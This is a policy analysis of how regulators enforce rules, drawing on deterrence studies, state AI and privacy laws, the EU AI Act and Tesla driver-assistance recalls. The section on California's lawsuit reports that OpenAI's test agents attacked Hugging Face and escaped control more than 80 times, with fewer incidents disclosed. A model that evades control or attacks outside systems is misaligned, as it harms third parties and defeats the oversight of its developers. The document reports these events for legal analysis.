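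Researchers found that an additional sanction prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators than at frequent ones. Threatening the infrequent violators cost regulators little, although these plants were not especially sensitive to fines. A regulator spends money on a threat mainly when it has to carry it out. Frequent violators broke the rules in 13% of months, compared with 0.4% for the others, so the regulator has to carry out the threat about 32 times as often against a frequent violator.

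This result is compatible with the case for escalation, because escalation can work much better than uniform fines and regulators can still take it too far. In the EPA simulation, doubling the fines for high-priority violators cut pollution damage by only 3.3%, so there was little left to gain from escalating further. Shimshack and Ward do not recommend equal fines for both groups either. Their result is more of a problem for rules that exempt every first offender from penalties. One of their examples is a 2010 proposal by a US government inspector general to end sanctions for first-time and infrequent violators of fishing rules. A statutory cure period does something similar, and so gives up the threat that costs the regulator least.

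The calculation assumes that regulators can observe violations at almost no cost. That is reasonable for plants that report their own discharges every month, but much less so when regulators have to find out whether a company has written an assessment.

### Inspections and publicity

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in hazardous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close. In congressional testimony under the same title, Levine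 (2012) added that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The researchers knew which firms the agency had picked but not the full list it had picked from. They had to choose comparison firms themselves, matching on industry, region and size, so the study was not a true randomised trial. The US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate for this reason, in a review with the same title as the paper. All the firms had a single site, and the study measured only specific deterrence, meaning the effect on the firms that were inspected. It also can't separate the effect of a threatened penalty from that of the practical help an inspector gives by pointing out a hazard.

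More enforcement does not always produce much more compliance. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a random set of factories. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, these factories became more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance improved only slightly.

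Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. On the extra visits, which went to plants chosen at random, they found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way of choosing plants, so this explanation depends on the researchers' model.

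Duflo and colleagues (2014) analysed 10,000 of the Indian regulator's dealings with plants and found that it also reserved most of its costly measures for extreme polluters. A citation would therefore usually have led to little expense for an ordinary factory. This fits the lack of response to formal notices at American paper mills, and suggests that the number of letters a regulator sends is a poor measure of its success.

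Publicity can have a large effect, however. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations and owed similar penalties, but only those above it got a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this near-random difference to isolate the effect of publicity on other workplaces. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

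Similar businesses within about three miles of the named workplace had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Those up to 50 kilometres away improved three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected every one of them, Johnson (2022) reported in slides for a talk. This is strong evidence of general deterrence. The effect was larger where local newspapers were strong, but there was no improvement where unions were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what their workers might do with the information.

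These press releases announced substantial fines, so the study does not show that publicity works without a penalty behind it. The EPA's watch list is a better test of whether it does, because being on the list carried no fine of its own. For several years the agency kept this list of high-priority violators that had been slow to fix their problems, and in 2011 it made the list public. According to Blundell, a 2016 study by Mary Evans found that the list reduced noncompliance by 23%. Blundell and colleagues note that publication brought plants attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

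A sanction without a fine can therefore work if other people can penalize the firm themselves. A reprimand from a data regulator might lead customers to leave or a school's parents to complain. If nobody reads the reprimand, it will probably have little effect, as at the paper mills.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

Fining one frontier AI developer could deter the others even though there are few of them. The average authority in the paper-mill study oversaw only about nine mills, and those mills evidently noticed what happened to each other. A handful of AI companies with large legal departments should notice a fine at least as quickly. Johnson's results are more relevant to the thousands of schools, employers and public bodies that buy AI systems. In that study, the effect was strongest close to the workplace that OSHA had named. A school in another part of the country may never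 hear that Chelmer Valley received a reprimand.

Hidden breaches are a bigger problem. Paper mills reported their own violations every month, and employees who falsified a report risked prison. A mill therefore knew that the authority would see a violation and was unsure only whether the authority would act, which a fine on a neighbour helped it judge. A company that skips a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can also hope that no regulator ever asks for one, so news of another company's fine should worry it less.

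The Indian inspectors got most of their results because they knew roughly which factories were dirty. A data regulator cannot easily tell from outside which companies have done their assessments, so its checks may be closer to the random visits that achieved so little. Duties to publish are easier to check, because anyone can see on release day whether a developer covered by California's law has published its summary of catastrophic risks. Fines for missing summaries might well work as fines did among the paper mills, at least in getting the summaries published.

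Environmental regulators can also compare a plant's emissions with a number in its permit, whereas an AI regulator has to judge a document. There is some evidence that fines improve paperwork. In the late 1980s OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine. The increase probably came from companies recording injuries they had previously left out, and many of those companies seem not to have been fined themselves.

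This example is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a duty to write assessments, though it is a simple before-and-after comparison. It also suggests a problem for researchers, because stricter enforcement of AI assessments could increase recorded risks while reducing actual ones. An injury log is also easier to check than an assessment, because an inspector can compare the log with medical claims but has no similar way to tell whether a company thought hard about a risk or copied a paragraph from its last DPIA.

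The timing of a launch weakens the comparison further. A plant that exceeds its pollution limit in March can comply in April, often just by improving maintenance, so a fine that arrives five months late still prevents pollution. A fine for launching an AI system without an assessment can affect only later launches, by that company or another. Among the paper mills, more than half of the effect had worn off by the second year, so a fine might have little effect on a company that launches a major product every two or three years.

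American air-pollution law treats its own one-off duty more strictly. A company needs a permit before it builds a major new source of pollution or substantially modifies an old one. Under the EPA rules that Blundell and colleagues describe, failing to get that permit unambiguously made a plant a high-priority violator, the top category, even on a first offense. The EPA did this despite being the regulator most associated with gradual escalation. Building without a permit is probably the nearest thing in these studies to launching an AI system before assessing it.

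Small fines changed how paper mills behaved, so fines may deter AI companies even though they are small relative to revenue. The authorities imposed 24 fines on the mills for 423 violations, an average of about $2,700 per violation. Mills with hundreds of employees changed their behaviour partly because complying cost little and partly, perhaps, because a fine also brought bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator.

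But the mills also had less to gain from breaking the rules. A mill avoided some maintenance and a little lost production, whereas an AI company may gain several weeks' lead over its competitors. For a large company, the EU's maximum fine for a missing DPIA is about one week's sales. Even if the company were certain to pay that much, it might expect to lose more by holding back an important product for a month or two.

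## How regulators have enforced data and AI rules

Data and AI regulators publish records of their own cases, which show what they found, what they asked for, what companies fixed and who paid. They have no equivalent of the monthly violation figures that researchers had for the paper mills. Connecticut's records are the most useful here because, for its first eighteen months, the state's privacy law let companies fix most violations without a penalty, and then that right expired.

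### Connecticut's cure period

The Connecticut Data Privacy Act took effect in July 2023. Companies must tell residents about their rights over their data and carry out a data protection assessment for processing that poses a heightened risk of harm. This assessment is the American counterpart of the DPIA. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. Until the end of 2024, if a violation seemed fixable, the attorney general had to notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation before suing.

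The Connecticut Attorney General's office sent over a dozen of these cure notices in the first six months, according to its *Report to the General Assembly’s General Law Committee* (2024). Ten were about privacy policies at businesses ranging from gyms to home improvement firms. Some policies didn't mention the new rights, and others had opt-out links that didn't work. Several companies rewrote their policies quickly, and some fixed problems the office had not raised. One company thought it was too small to be covered by the law but made the changes anyway because it hoped to grow.

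By April 2025, the Connecticut Attorney General's office had sent more than two dozen cure notices in three sweeps of companies' privacy notices. Nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply, according to the office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). But the office was still finding other companies whose privacy notices had "glaring facial deficiencies", meaning faults that anyone could see by reading them. Some companies had not updated their privacy notices for years.

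The Connecticut Attorney General's next annual report, *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025*, covers the first year without the right to cure. The table combines cases from all three reports.

| What the office found | What it did | What the company did | Payment to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty privacy notices at over two dozen companies | Sent cure notices | Nearly all took steps to comply | None reported, apart from TicketNetwork |
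| An unreadable privacy notice with broken links at TicketNetwork, a ticket seller | Sent a cure notice in November 2023 | Fixed the faults in December 2024 | $85,000 |
| Inadequate consent for using health data at a telehealth company | Sent a cure notice | Changed its consent process and carried out a data protection assessment | None reported |
| A large retailer's plan to expand payment by palm scan | Sent a letter of inquiry | Answered the office's questions and resolved its concerns | None reported |
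| A data breach that Omni Healthcare reported after more than fourteen months | Negotiated a settlement | Agreed to report promptly in future | $105,000 |

TicketNetwork reached the first settlement under the privacy law. The company paid because it had missed the 60-day deadline by almost eleven months. It would have owed nothing if it had fixed its notice by January 2024. The office reported no payments under the law in 2025 from companies whose only fault was the original violation.

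The office kept using much the same methods after the cure period ended. It continued its sweeps of privacy notices, for a total of five. In August 2025, it joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that seemed to be ignoring opt-out signals from people's browsers, asking them to comply immediately. A company that received such a letter could still expect a chance to fix the problem, but it no longer had a right to one. The office wrote that it was ready to use its full powers, "especially as we move further away from the cure window".

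The office relied less on notices in cases about children's privacy. In the first year of the state's new rules on minors, it issued two violation notices but mostly sent requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and not easily "fixed". Most AI assessments raise similar problems. A company can repair a dead link within 60 days, but it may need much longer to change how a chatbot treats teenagers, and the office may need months to find out what is wrong with the chatbot.

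In the 2025 report, the Connecticut Attorney General also wrote that companies should assess a risky activity before they begin it and that assessments "should not be done after the fact". The office can demand a copy of an assessment during an investigation and said it would keep doing so. That gives companies some reason to have one ready, even though the public may never see it.

### What Connecticut's record can show

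Taken at face value, these reports suggest strong specific deterrence and weak general deterrence. Companies that received a notice mostly acted on it, while many others apparently did nothing until they received one. We would expect this from the calculation of a firm's costs. A company that has received a notice knows the office is watching and has a deadline. Other companies had only a small chance of receiving a notice, and the first one cost them nothing beyond the fixes they were already required to make.

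There are other explanations, though. The office was looking for bad notices, so it is not surprising that it found some. It didn't publish how many notices it had read, so nobody can tell whether faulty ones were common or becoming rarer. Compliance could have improved greatly across the state and still left enough offenders to occupy six lawyers.

The recipients' response may also look better than it was, because "taking steps" falls short of curing every violation. In its first report, the office said that all of its cases had needed follow-up and that some companies' fixes had not fully resolved its concerns. Rewriting a web page also takes little work, so we can't infer from a high response rate here how many companies would delay or redesign a product after a similar letter.

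It is also unclear whether the cure period caused the other companies' poor performance. Some may never have heard of the law. The workplace-safety press releases that Johnson studied named the employer and announced a large penalty, and neighbouring businesses responded. Connecticut's notices announced no penalty, and the office rarely named the companies it wrote to, describing them instead as, for example, a national cremation services company or a large car manufacturer. The notices' apparent failure to influence other firms may therefore be due to secrecy as much as to leniency.

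A better test would take a random sample of privacy notices from before and after January 2025 and compare the change with that in a state such as Virginia, which has kept its right to cure. Differences between states would still be hard to detect because many national companies publish one notice for the whole country. Data protection assessments would be even harder to test because researchers cannot download them.

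The office sometimes tried to reach companies it had not contacted. After sending a cure notice to a supermarket that used facial recognition against shoplifters, it published guidance for all retailers. In it, the office told them they must carry out an assessment and advised them to adopt procedures for the assessment before deploying the technology. No one has reported whether other shops followed the guidance.

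Connecticut's handling of data breaches is closer to the problem of a missed launch deadline, because a company that warns people late cannot undo the delay. A separate state law gives companies 60 days from discovering a breach to tell the attorney general and the people affected. The attorney general's office started with warning letters and then demanded money in the worst cases. Nextiva and Horne each paid $15,000 in 2024, after delays of almost four years and more than two years, respectively. The office also said that a company that was late again after a warning could face a higher penalty, because the violation would count as wilful.

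That policy closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but it has not clearly ended the delays. The office sent 63 warning letters about late notices in 2025, compared with "dozens" the year before, while reported breaches fell slightly, from 1,900 to just over 1,830. The increase in letters could mean that more companies were late or that the office was more diligent. Larger payments such as Omni's are too recent to have had much effect.

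### Whether a missed assessment can be cured

Texas has gone further than Connecticut by including a permanent cure period in its AI law. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, the attorney general must notify a company and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation, documents the fix and makes any internal policy changes needed to prevent another.

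For companies that do not fix the violation, the act has three levels of penalty:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers incurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues

The act mostly bans particular practices, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. It doesn't impose a general duty to assess systems before launch, so a company doesn't violate the act merely by launching a chatbot it hasn't tested.

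The act gives companies some reason to test, because a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing. This includes *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A company can also use the defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency. But the defence applies even when the company discovers the violation after launch, so it gives companies little reason to test before then. Texas asks for an assessment in advance mainly from companies that apply to its *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised programme in which they can try out AI systems with some legal requirements waived. They must describe the possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and how they would limit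 any harm.

The penalty levels raise the question, which matters well beyond Texas, of whether a company that misses a required pre-launch assessment can cure the violation later. One view is that it can, by writing the assessment and making any recommended changes, because the product is then as safe as the law was meant to make it and future users get the full benefit. Another view is that the violation was complete on launch day, because a late assessment, even with the right contents, misses the deadline and does nothing for people who have already used the product.

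The second view fits the purpose of the duty better, since a late assessment can't inform the decision to launch. If completing the assessment late fully remedied the breach, the words "before launch" would have no practical effect on a company willing to wait for a notice.

Texas may have to answer this question under its separate privacy law, which requires data protection assessments for some kinds of risky processing and gives companies a permanent 30-day right to cure violations. Connecticut's law let the attorney general decide whether a cure was possible. The telehealth company did its assessment only after receiving a cure notice, and the attorney general's office described this as a good result. A year later, the same office was telling companies not to leave assessments until afterwards. The two positions are compatible if the office accepts a late assessment as a repair but not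 as full compliance, though a company reading about the first case could easily miss the distinction.

A legislature could write that distinction into law by letting a late assessment stop a daily penalty without cancelling the days already counted. At the Texas rates, a company that ran a product for nine months without a required assessment would owe between roughly $540,000 and $10.8 million. A company that missed the deadline would still have a reason to finish the assessment quickly, which a single fixed fine doesn't provide. Under the current Texas act, a company that cures the violation within 60 days of the notice pays nothing for the earlier days.

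### California's frontier AI law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no cure period, a set time in which a developer can fix a violation before facing a penalty. The governor approved the bill in September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026. Frontier model developers must publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it, as Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

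The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company but requires the company to follow it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. The law's effect on the timing of assessments therefore depends on how precisely a company has written its promises. A company can break the law by releasing a system before finishing a particular test only if it promised to finish that test first. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

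The first public dispute came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not, according to tests and its internal experts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

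OpenAI had tested the model before release. But the company acknowledged that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and it explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A condition for release is much weaker if the company can decide what it means on the day of release. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule first.

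The group made a second allegation in September 2026, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of a model, but had not published them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is easier to check than the first because people can look for the documents on OpenAI's website. However, it concerns only publication, and OpenAI may have done the assessments and kept them private.

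After the first allegation, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is normal practice for a prosecutor, but it limits what other developers can learn. They cannot tell, for example, whether the office looked into the matter and decided that OpenAI's reading was reasonable, or did nothing for lack of time.

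A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For a company just large enough to count as a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a fine alone would not make a company delay an important model, but it could matter if it came with bad publicity or if customers and investors took it as a sign of worse problems.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

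On 16 November 2026 California took OpenAI to court over its internal testing, in particular the July breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it.

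The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. But SB 53 is a poor fit for these events. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and counts a model's deception of its developer only in certain circumstances. Its main publication duties apply when a developer deploys a model, and OpenAI had not released these experimental models. Earlier in the year, the Florida Attorney General also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection and nuisance law, in a suit that seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable as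 well.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the unfair competition law, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, could produce a far larger sum. The orders and the loss of profits could matter more to OpenAI than either figure.

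In August, OpenAI published a report on the incident and said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. California still opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, a clear departure from remediation-first enforcement. The state may have sued partly because the investigation went badly. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and heavily summarised accounts of a few incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as a central part of the case. If it is, other developers may learn to cooperate with investigators rather than to assess their models earlier.

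No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit is also weak evidence on whether regulators punish companies for launching before they assess, because the harm occurred while OpenAI was assessing its models. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to run tests safely. They could secure their test environments, as the state wants, or avoid the most dangerous tests. Avoiding those tests would make pre-deployment evaluations less informative. A state that punishes unsafe testing therefore also needs a way to penalize developers for skipping tests, and SB 53 does this only when a developer has promised to run them.

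### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models a year before the European Commission could fine them for breaches. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU, must evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The Commission also said that during the first year it would treat companies that signed the code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they hadn't yet met every commitment.

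The Commission can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about eleven days' sales, a much more serious threat than California's maximum penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission has begun by requesting information, a sensible first step for a regulator that can't see the assessments it is supposed to enforce. A developer that ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying duty. By requesting the original assessment and its date, the Commission could find out whether the developer finished it before releasing the model. The answers will usually remain confidential, so the requests will probably affect mainly the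 companies that receive them.

The act also lets the Commission seek remediation first. Before ordering a developer to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Unlike the cure periods in Texas and Connecticut, this gives the developer no right to escape a penalty, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks a binding commitment. But the Commission could still settle a case about a late risk assessment in exchange for better assessments in future, and other developers would then have to guess whether they would get the same treatment.

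The EU's AI Act has a separate category for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Their makers must check that a system meets the legal requirements before putting it on the market. This is one of the world's strictest duties to assess AI before launch. It was due to begin for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

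A company that launches in 2026 without this check breaks no duty, but the postponement favoured companies that had put off their preparations. Those that had done nothing got another sixteen months, while those that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little from being on time. It is unclear whether companies now expect later deadlines to move too, though it would be reasonable for them to consider the possibility.

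The high-risk rules will generally apply to a system launched before the deadline only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without the check as long as the design stays much the same, while a company that waits until January 2028 must do the check first. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, and perhaps also to avoid improvements that would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

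The EU AI Act's exemption for existing general-purpose models is temporary. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the act. This seems better for fast-changing technology than a permanent exemption, because a company that launches early gains only some extra time to comply.

### Why regulators ask for a fix first

Lack of staff is the most concrete reason Connecticut wrote to companies instead of suing them. Its privacy team had four lawyers when the legislature passed the state's privacy law and six after the law took effect. The same team reviews every data breach reported to the state, about 1,800 in 2023, and takes part in investigations with other states. The Connecticut Attorney General had money for a technical specialist but struggled to hire one under the state's job classifications. The team was too small to take two dozen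 companies to court over their privacy notices, but most of them did what it asked in its letters.

Connecticut sent many letters about privacy notices and reached one settlement, which fits Nyborg and Telle's case for warnings. But the regulator in their model audits every firm, while Connecticut's small office read only a selection of websites.

Speed is another reason. Several Connecticut companies corrected their policies soon after the first notices, whereas a contested lawsuit can take years. In the palm-scanning case, the Connecticut Attorney General wrote that it had resolved its concerns "upfront" because the retailer cooperated. By the time of the inquiry, however, the retailer already had the system in hundreds of American locations, including several in Connecticut. The office's questions may have protected customers of stores that got the system later, but other customers had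 already scanned their palms. Cooperation is also not always quick, as TicketNetwork's thirteen months show.

Regulators also hesitate to penalise companies for misreading a new law. Connecticut asked its legislature to clarify several parts of the privacy act within the act's first two years, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because companies did not yet have the standards. It would be unfair to fine a company for failing to anticipate an interpretation that the regulator had not settled. This argument for leniency is strongest in disputes about whether a rule covers a product or how detailed an assessment must be. It is much weaker when a company knew it had to do an assessment before launch and had not started, and it weakens for every company once a regulator has published clear guidance.

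## Recalls of driver-assistance software

The United States normally regulates cars by requiring fixes after they go on sale. Since the 1960s, carmakers have certified for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, and they can start selling them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in later, when it checks vehicles already on sale or investigates complaints and crashes. According to NHTSA's *Recalls* page, the maker must recall a vehicle that falls short of a minimum safety standard or poses an unreasonable safety risk. Driver-assistance software therefore probably has the longest record of correction after sale of any kind of AI product.

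The manufacturer is also the first to judge which standards apply. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The audit will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply to the Cybercab. Under self-certification, Tesla can carry passengers while the audit continues.

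Makers of driver-assistance software had even less to certify. When Tesla introduced Autopilot, no federal standard covered how such software should keep drivers attentive, so Tesla missed no deadline by selling it. The later recall shows how long correction can take when the law requires no assessment before sale, but it was not a late attempt to comply with an existing rule.

### The Autopilot investigation

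Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 reports that Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles (Fortune, 2024). In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to study more crashes and test the cars.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes what its staff found in 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. They set aside 489, either because they lacked data or because the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

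- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident.

These 467 crashes injured 54 people and killed 14. Without the number of miles driven, the count can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. NHTSA based its case instead on Autopilot's design. It argued that Autopilot did so much of the driving, and was so easy to switch on, that drivers came to trust it, but its checks on their attention were weak. NHTSA concluded that this mismatch "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

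If the misuse was foreseeable, an assessment before sale might have found it. Some of NHTSA's evidence could come only from cars in use, because it took hundreds of crashes to establish the three patterns. But the agency also evaluated the cars by hand, compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and reviewed research on how people supervise automation. Tesla could have done much of this before releasing at least the later versions. NHTSA, however, already knew from the crashes what to look for.

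The agency discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December, 28 months after the first investigation began and 18 months after the upgrade. The recall covered all 2,031,220 Teslas in the country with any version of Autopilot. Some had been on the road for less than 28 months, because Tesla kept selling cars with Autopilot during the investigation.

Installing the remedy took far less time than deciding on it. Tesla sent it to the cars as a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 1,821,966 vehicles, about 90%, had received it or needed no repair by the end of March 2024. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives a figure of 98.8% by the end of 2025, with 23,728 vehicles remaining. If the investigation had finished a year sooner, most drivers would have had the remedy about a year sooner.

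A software recall is also cheap. When a maker has to replace a mechanical part, it pays for every car it repairs. Tesla had to write the update and deal with the publicity, but sending the update to two million cars cost little more than sending it to one. A maker that expects to fix faults this cheaply has less reason to find them before it sells the cars.

### Whether the remedy worked

The recall was supposed to give drivers more effective warnings and make it clearer which mode the car was in. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars. The same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

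NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains why. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Twenty updated cars had crashed in ways that matched the three groups. In early tests with the camera obscured, the agency's testers found no difference in how the warnings began before and after the update, as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

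The twenty crashes are the weakest of these reasons, because NHTSA recorded no injuries in them and again gave no mileage, so the crash rate may well have fallen. The opt-in is a more serious fault, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to choose stricter controls. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated-vehicle safety, told reporters he struggled to believe that much analysis had gone into proving the remedy would improve safety. If he is right, even the assessment that followed the crashes was limited.

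NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left some related updates out of the recall. Fortune reported that one was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a car slides on a film of water, and another to reduce collisions in high-speed turn lanes. A company that can change its software at any time can fix a dangerous fault without calling it a defect. Drivers may be just as safe, but recall records will then undercount the faults, and the regulator may not know there is a fix to check.

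The agency could still demand a further recall, limit where drivers may use Autopilot, or make Tesla disable it until it is fixed. It does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, 31 months after the inquiry opened. That is longer than the time between the first investigation and the recall. Nobody outside the agency and Tesla can tell whether the inquiry has taken this long because the question is hard or because it has a low priority.

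Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether FSD fails to detect when poor visibility is impairing it and therefore fails to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) put the number of cars with the software at 2,410,002. Seventeen months after opening this investigation, the agency upgraded it as well. The investigation then covered 3,203,754 cars, including models built since the first estimate, according to NHTSA's second document titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If NHTSA finds a defect, about 800,000 more cars will need the remedy than when the investigation began.

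Regulators don't always find a defect, even after a long investigation. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its inquiry into the 695,000 cars in July 2026, citing the low hazard demonstrated. A rule that kept cars off the market until the regulator had settled every such suspicion would have delayed these Teslas for years, with little gain in safety.

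### Approval before sale in Europe

The European Union uses *type approval*, in which a national authority must approve a design before the maker can sell it. American drivers were using FSD long before any EU country allowed it. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, was the first to approve the system and was still the only one at the end of April 2026. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed by mid-June, although Tesla still had some tests to pass in Belgium (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). The number of countries reached eight in October (The News International, 2026, *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*).

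For approval across the whole EU, Tesla needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 national governments on a committee. Germany's transport minister came out in favour in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). By 25 November Tesla had the support of 12 countries, but the committee had postponed its meeting again (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The vote could now take place on 15 December, according to *Q&A: EU approval of Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. Tesla Assisted Driving is the system's new name in Europe.

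While they waited, European drivers avoided whatever harm the software did in America, and European officials had time to study the American record. But the drivers also went without any benefits. Tesla argues that FSD reduces crashes, and if it does, the delay will have left some Europeans less safe. However, a Reuters investigation, summarised by The News International, concluded that the evidence was weaker than Tesla claims.

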